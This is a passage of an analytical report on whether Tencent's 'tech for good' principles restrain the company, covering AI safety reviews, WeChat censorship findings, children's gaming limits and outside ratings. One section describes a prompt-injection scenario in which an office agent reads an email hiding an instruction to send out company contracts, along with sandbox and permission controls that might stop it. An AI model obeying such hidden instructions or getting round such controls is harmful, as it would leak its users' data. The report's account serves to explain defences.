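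If Guo has a say in Tencent's AI, it is most likely through the pre-launch review. Tencent does not name him in its account of the process or say whether the lawyers can block a launch.

Some of these measures are also legal requirements. National rules require Tencent to label AI-generated content, for example, whatever its own principles. In Tencent's social value report of June 2025, however, Ma described "AI for good" as the company's own drive rather than an outside demand, according to Huanqiu's *AI向善成为内在驱动力 腾讯发布2024年度可持续社会价值报告*.

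Tencent Cloud, the company's cloud computing business, has outside certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work and does not show that any particular model is safe. Neither the principles nor the ESG report's account of them includes the thresholds a model must meet, test results or an outside audit of a model. A reader can learn that red-teaming takes place, but not what the testers found or whether Tencent ever delayed a release as a result.

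### Securing models and agents

Zhu Dianjun (朱殿君), a Tencent vice president and the company's editor-in-chief, has given the most detailed recent account of its safeguards. On 15 September 2026 he told a forum on AI safety governance in Jinan that the stronger a model is, the heavier the responsibility for safety.

Zhu described protections at three stages of a model's life cycle. During training, Tencent isolates computing resources to prevent leaks of data and model files. While answering requests, the model runs inside a protected area of the hardware so that outsiders cannot steal or alter the information it handles. At the application stage, a firewall checks the model's inputs and outputs for attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make the model misbehave. Other systems filter harmful content.

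He then turned to AI agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they operate software tools. Tencent confines an agent to a "sandbox", a restricted environment, and blocks abnormal actions as they happen. An agent needs separate permission for each tool, and the system records its actions. Tencent's security staff also work with outside suppliers to check the add-on skills that agents use. If an office agent read an email containing a hidden instruction to send out the company's contracts, the sandbox might block the transfer. If it didn't, the agent might still lack permission to send files, and investigators would have a record of the attempt.

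Zhu summed up the aims for agents as visible, controllable, trustworthy and traceable (可视、可控、可信、可溯). Ma used the same Chinese word for "controllable" in 2018, when he was asking how to prevent AI from harming humanity. Zhu used it more narrowly, to mean limiting an agent's permissions. Such limits are much easier to put into practice, and they would also restrict an agent that went wrong without being attacked. They do not show whether a model would try to get round them, and Zhu gave no figures for how often the defences fail. He was also describing security products that Tencent offers to customers.

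### Human control in November 2026

Human control in Ma's broader sense came up again two months later, when senior managers made it one of three conditions for "people-centred AI" in their anniversary talk. The other two were benefit to people and society, and support for human creativity. 凤凰网科技 published the notes on 16 November without identifying who said this, so the statement can be attributed only to the management as a group, not to Ma or Guo.

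All three conditions have roots in ARCC. Human control comes from "controllable", and the other two come from "available", which in the 2020 slides included human wellbeing and creativity. Reliability and comprehensibility are missing from the conditions, although reliability is hard to separate from control, because managers cannot be sure of controlling a system that behaves unpredictably.

The managers' claim that a diversity of AI systems makes AI safer is harder to assess. Variety could help if one company's model had a flaw that others lacked, or if it kept any single developer from dominating. It would also mean more models to test and more companies that might skimp on safety, and the notes contain no explanation of why the benefits should outweigh these risks.

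In the same talk, the managers told staff to make decisions immediately, flatten the organisation and break with old management processes. They did not say whether this applied to the safety reviews Tencent had described in April. Those reviews involve several departments, and a company in a hurry might shorten them.

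## Whether "tech for good" restrains Tencent

### What would count as restraint

A principle restrains a company if the company changes, delays or drops a product because of it, gives something up by doing so, and isn't simply obeying a law or an official order. A feature that also raises profit is poor evidence of restraint, since Tencent would probably have built it anyway.

Outsiders can rarely observe this kind of restraint. Tencent does not publish a list of products it rejected on ethical grounds, so the public would not know about a project that managers quietly dropped. Chinese companies also tend to act shortly before a rule is issued, once officials or state newspapers have made clear what they want, so these steps are only half voluntary. WeChat's decision in 2025 to keep the accounts of users who had died may meet the standard. Tencent says keeping them costs money, and there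 is no sign that a regulator asked for it. But the sacrifice is small, and the slogan matters more in decisions where Tencent has a lot to lose.

### Censorship and surveillance on WeChat

Seng Yee Lau made an unusually strong claim for self-restraint in a 2019 Financial Times interview, which the marketing publisher WARC summarised. He traced "tech for good" to the philosophical idea that human good comes from within a person, not from government enforcement. He said Tencent cares "more about user privacy" because it began as a social network, and that it must keep its integrity "above the requirements of the law". He called the European Union's data protection law "a huge inspiration".

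Chinese law leaves little room for "tech for good" to restrain Tencent's censorship on WeChat. It holds platforms responsible for what their users post, under vague bans on content such as posts that damage the state's honour, and companies that don't comply risk fines or the loss of their licences. In 2023 the internet regulator fined Tencent over illegal and pornographic content on QQ, its older messaging service, and warned it about WeChat, according to Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025). Tencent could not lawfully stop censoring mainland accounts, so its treatment of users abroad is a fairer test of its principles.

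#### Citizen Lab's experiments

The main evidence on users abroad comes from *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The group had already found that WeChat censors messages to and from accounts first registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, without telling users. It had found no such censorship between foreign accounts. Citizen Lab later explained that when someone asked whether those accounts were also free from surveillance, its researchers at first thought they were, then looked for a way to measure it.

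They relied on the way WeChat blocks files. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, that identifies a file. WeChat keeps an index of the hashes of files it has already judged sensitive and instantly blocks any matching file sent to a mainland account. It analyses unfamiliar files more slowly, looking for banned text or a resemblance to banned pictures, and adds the hashes of those that fail to the index.

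The researchers set up two group chats, one with three accounts with Canadian phone numbers and the other with two Canadian accounts and one mainland account. They sent a new sensitive file in the Canadian chat, then in the mixed one. If WeChat blocked the file at once in the mixed chat, it must have analysed the file when only foreign accounts were sharing it.

| Test | Blocked after first passing through the Canadian chat | Blocked when sent only to the mixed chat |
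|---|---|---|
| Documents naming the banned Falun Gong movement | 3 of 3 | 0 of at least 100 |
| Cartoons commemorating the dissident Liu Xiaobo | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless pictures with the same hashes as sensitive ones | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The test with cartoons is the least clear-cut, because WeChat could sometimes recognise a sensitive image immediately. Even so, the researchers calculated that a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. For the test with harmless pictures, they exploited a known weakness in WeChat's hash method to make each one share a hash with a sensitive picture. They sent only the sensitive version to the Canadian chat and only the harmless version to the mixed chat, where WeChat blocked it. The two pictures looked nothing alike, so WeChat must have stored the hash from the foreign users' conversation.

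In ten trials, half of them with a Belgian account, the researchers recalled a document immediately after sending it, but an hour later WeChat still blocked it for the mainland account.

Citizen Lab ran these tests between November 2019 and January 2020, so they cannot show when the practice began or whether it continues in 2026. The researchers did not find WeChat censoring messages between foreign accounts. Digital Trends reported that they also had no evidence that the Chinese government had ordered the surveillance.

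#### Tencent's reply

In a statement carried by Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020), Tencent said that it took the findings seriously and that content shared among international users was private. But a company can keep a file private from other users and still scan it, so the statement does not address the experiments' findings. Citizen Lab had asked Tencent's international data protection office whether it used foreign users' files in this way and on what legal basis it could share the hashes with the Chinese service. The office did not answer, and neither version of WeChat's privacy policy made the practice clear.

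Tencent may never have decided to use foreigners' files for censorship. Engineers could have built one scanner for all of WeChat without thinking to separate foreign users' files from Chinese users' files. That would still be a failure by the standards of "ethics by design", which is supposed to catch such oversights early. Telling users about the scanning would have done Tencent little harm beyond embarrassment, and Lau's promise to go beyond the law surely covers at least that disclosure.

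Tencent has responded better to some technical criticism. According to Global Voices, after Citizen Lab reported weak encryption in WeChat and Tencent's Sogou keyboard app, the company fixed all the problems in Sogou but did not adopt the recommendations for WeChat.

#### The FreeWeChat dispute

A later dispute concerns FreeWeChat, an archive run by the anti-censorship group GreatFire. It copies WeChat posts containing sensitive words, marks those that later disappear, and has preserved more than 700,000 censored posts. In June 2025 a security firm acting for Tencent asked FreeWeChat's American hosting company, Vultr, to suspend the site, according to Index on Censorship's *China media giant Tencent gags anti-censorship website FreeWeChat* (2025). Vultr gave notice in November that it would end its service, and GreatFire moved the site to another host.

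Tencent argued that FreeWeChat infringed its trademarks and copyright. A company may reasonably object to a site that uses its product's name and offers an app of its own. But the letter to Vultr also complained that the site was "displaying articles which are censored/blocked by WeChat official channels", which is unrelated to brand confusion. Index on Censorship is not a neutral source, since it helped GreatFire respond and organised a letter of support from 17 other groups. Still, its account of the complaint suggests that Tencent's lawyers were trying to extend Chinese censorship to an American server. No Chinese order to do so has come to light. If Tencent acted on its own initiative, its principles did not restrain it, even though it could easily have done nothing.

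### Children's games

Games offer better evidence of restraint, because Tencent limited some children's play before the state required it. The order of events matters:

| Date | Who acted | New limits for minors |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Regulators | Online computer games had to halve in-game rewards after three hours of play and stop them after five. |
| July 2017 | Tencent | In the mobile game *Honor of Kings*, children under 12 got one hour a day and could not play after 9 p.m. Older minors got two hours. |
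| September 2018 | Tencent | The company began checking the identities of new *Honor of Kings* players against police records, and later extended the checks to its other games. |
| November 2019 | Regulators | All online games had to limit minors to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, with no play from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. Monthly spending caps were 200 yuan for ages 8 to 15 and 400 yuan for ages 16 and 17. |
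| 3 August 2021 | Tencent | The company announced a limit of one hour a day, or two on holidays, and no spending by children under 12, starting with *Honor of Kings*. |
| 30 August 2021 | Regulators | Minors could play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. |

The 2017 limits come closest to real restraint. The 2007 rules had been written for computer games, and Tencent acted on its most popular mobile game more than two years before the state set daily hours for all online games. It also gave up some of children's playing time and spending, though children could get round the limits by borrowing an adult's account or switching to another game.

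However, Tencent was already under pressure. Parents and teachers had complained about *Honor of Kings*, officials had published draft rules on protecting children online, and the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the game within days of Tencent's announcement. The slogan is an unlikely cause, because "tech for good" was then a new research project at the institute and did not become part of Tencent's mission until November 2019, the month regulators issued their daily limits. Tencent may have acted out of concern for children, fear of regulation or both.

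The August 2021 limits are weaker evidence. Tencent announced them hours after a newspaper belonging to the state news agency Xinhua called games "spiritual opium" and the company's shares fell sharply. Tencent presented the limits as going further than the law and suggested that the industry discuss banning games for children under 12. Both points are fair, but the timing shows that Tencent was responding to the state.

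Tencent later told investors that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of playing time in its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier. Their share of spending fell from 4.8 to 1.1 per cent. These falls coincided with the strictest state limits. Judging by these figures, Tencent could have restricted children's play much more tightly in earlier years and lost at most a small part of its games revenue, but it did not do so until regulators insisted. The face checks on older people's accounts help enforce the state's limits, so they show that Tencent takes compliance seriously but not that its principles go beyond the law.

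### The regulatory campaign of 2021

Regulating games was one part of a wider government campaign against what it called the disorderly expansion of capital. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba, Tencent's main rival, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Nine days later Tencent announced its social value strategy, with an initial 50 billion yuan. In August, a day after Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity" and a fairer distribution of wealth, Tencent promised another 50 billion yuan.

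Pony Ma's audio speech to the Shanghai AI conference came between the two announcements. He talked about searching for new stars with China's National Astronomical Observatory and about AI in health care and city management, repeated "tech for good", and did not mention the campaign, according to Feng. The market regulator had just announced 22 fines of 500,000 yuan each over technology companies' merger deals. Tencent received five of the fines, and the total of 2.5 million yuan was trivial beside its social spending. Two days after the speech, the regulator blocked a Tencent-backed merger of the game-streaming companies Huya and Douyu. Later that month it ordered Tencent to give up exclusive rights to recorded music.

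Regulators also found that Tencent's apps, including WeChat, were collecting "excessive" amounts of personal information, and in November 2021 they ordered an inspection of the apps before Tencent could update them, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Digital platforms*. Two and a half years earlier, Lau had said that Tencent would hold itself to a higher standard than the law.

Tencent attributes the spending to the pandemic and its mission. This is partly credible, because the slogan is older than the campaign. But the timing and size of the two pledges are hard to explain without pressure from regulators. The main changes to Tencent's business that year, in mergers, music rights and app updates, came from official orders.

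### Ethics washing and other objections

Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when it publishes ethical principles to improve its image or avoid regulation without changing what it does. Only part of this charge fits Tencent well. Principles were unlikely to keep Chinese regulators away, and in 2021 they did not, though they may have helped Tencent show officials that it shared their aims. The concern that the principles mainly serve Tencent's image is stronger, and scholars of AI ethics have given several reasons why corporate principles often fail to change conduct.

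One problem is vagueness. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, where ethical principles work fairly well. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long professional traditions and proven ways of putting principles into practice, and can lose their licences. AI developers mostly lack these, so they can agree on a word such as "fairness" but mean different things by it. Under Tencent's 2020 wellbeing criterion, for example, products should contribute to a "healthy online environment", which could mean less bullying or fewer political posts.

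"Tech for good" also lacks enforcement. McNamara and colleagues tested the effect of a professional code in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work and told some of them to consider the code. The instruction made no significant difference to their answers. A short exercise on paper cannot show what years of training or a strict manager might do, but the result is evidence against the idea that publishing principles is enough.

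Tencent also pays for research on its own slogan. It funded an academic conference in Singapore in November 2025, and its partner there acknowledged that the event would not have been possible without the money. The proceedings, Tencent and the Centre for Governance and Sustainability's *Technology for Good* (2025), list the company as co-publisher. Organisers chose 20 papers and commentaries for presentation from 134 submissions, and four of the 20 have a Tencent product in the title. The centre, part of the National University of Singapore, supplied both editors, and none of the six judges worked for Tencent. The programme also covered young people's overuse of phones and the spread of negative emotion by algorithms, which are awkward subjects for a company that sells games and social media. The funding doesn't make the papers wrong, but it gives researchers who hope to be invited again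 a reason to study how technology does good and to avoid studying WeChat's censorship.

The objection most specific to China is that a company's idea of good may follow the state's. In *Red Lines*, a report for an American security think tank, Remler (2026) argues that China's AI rules are chiefly an instrument of political control. They require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and developers to pass a security assessment before release, and he says no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party's requests. Remler writes about threats to the United States, so he has little reason to discuss how the same rules help Chinese users, for example by requiring labels on fake videos. If he is right that companies cannot refuse the party, "tech for good" can still improve Tencent's products, but it cannot protect users from the government.

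#### What principles can still do

Defenders of corporate principles reasonably reply that principles can influence a design early, when changes are easier to make, and can prepare a company for regulation. For example, Tencent's 2018 identity checks helped children, and they also helped its business because much of the necessary system was already running when the state required real-name registration for all games a year later.

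Principles may also give employees something to cite. An engineer who objects to scanning foreigners' files is in a stronger position if the company has publicly promised to respect privacy. She still needs somebody to complain to and protection from retaliation, and Tencent's principles provide neither. Even one example of a Tencent employee who stopped or changed a product by appealing to "tech for good" would make this argument much more convincing, but a search found none.

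The search also found no critic who addresses Guo Kaitian by name; critics direct their complaints at Tencent or WeChat. Guo's responsibility for legal affairs, public policy and information security makes him a natural person to question about several of these disputes, but nothing shows what he decided in any of them.

### Outside ratings

The most detailed outside rating of Tencent concerns digital rights, not AI safety. The research organisation Ranking Digital Rights scores 14 large technology companies on governance, freedom of expression and privacy, mostly by examining the policies and data they publish. Tencent came eleventh in 2025 with 30 per cent, according to Altiorem's summary of the results, *Ranking digital rights*. Microsoft came first with only 50 per cent, and Alibaba and Baidu each scored 33 per cent.

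Tencent scored 8 per cent on algorithmic transparency, tied with Apple, Amazon and Samsung for the lowest score. Alibaba scored 36 per cent under the same Chinese laws, so the law cannot fully explain Tencent's result. The score is also hard to reconcile with the "comprehensible" principle, which Tencent had been promoting for six years.

Tencent has improved on its 2017 score of 22 per cent. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) credits it with regularly assessing how government rules affect users' rights, but found that its explanation of how it handles private requests to remove content had become outdated or incomplete. Tencent has also joined the United Nations Global Compact and promised to uphold the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Global Voices. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) links the progress of Alibaba and its Chinese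 peers largely to the regulatory crackdown and pressure from international investors. If that is right, regulators and investors did more than the slogan to make Tencent open. Tencent did not respond when invited to comment on its previous rating, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tencent did not respond to Ranking Digital Rights Scorecard 2022* (2022).

There is less evidence on AI safety. The best-known comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), does not cover Tencent. Its July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute chose them mainly for the strength of their models and their continued investment, so Tencent's absence is not a judgement on its safety. The highest grade was C+. Among Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D- and DeepSeek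 got F. Reviewers criticised the Chinese companies for leaving the gravest risks to government guidance, an approach described in one comment as "complete passivity". Tencent's published principles might earn it some credit on this point, but its failure to disclose red lines and test results would probably count against it.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, tests Tencent's models. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* notes a steep rise in the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Concordia's risk index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards work, so the rise may partly reflect a more capable model. The result is also old, as Concordia's *AI Safety in China* lists two later updates. The more recent one, in August 2026, reported that risk indices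 had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. A search found no scores for Tencent in either update.

Voluntary commitments are another possible measure. Seventeen Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The paper names Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among the original signatories, but whether Tencent signed is unconfirmed.
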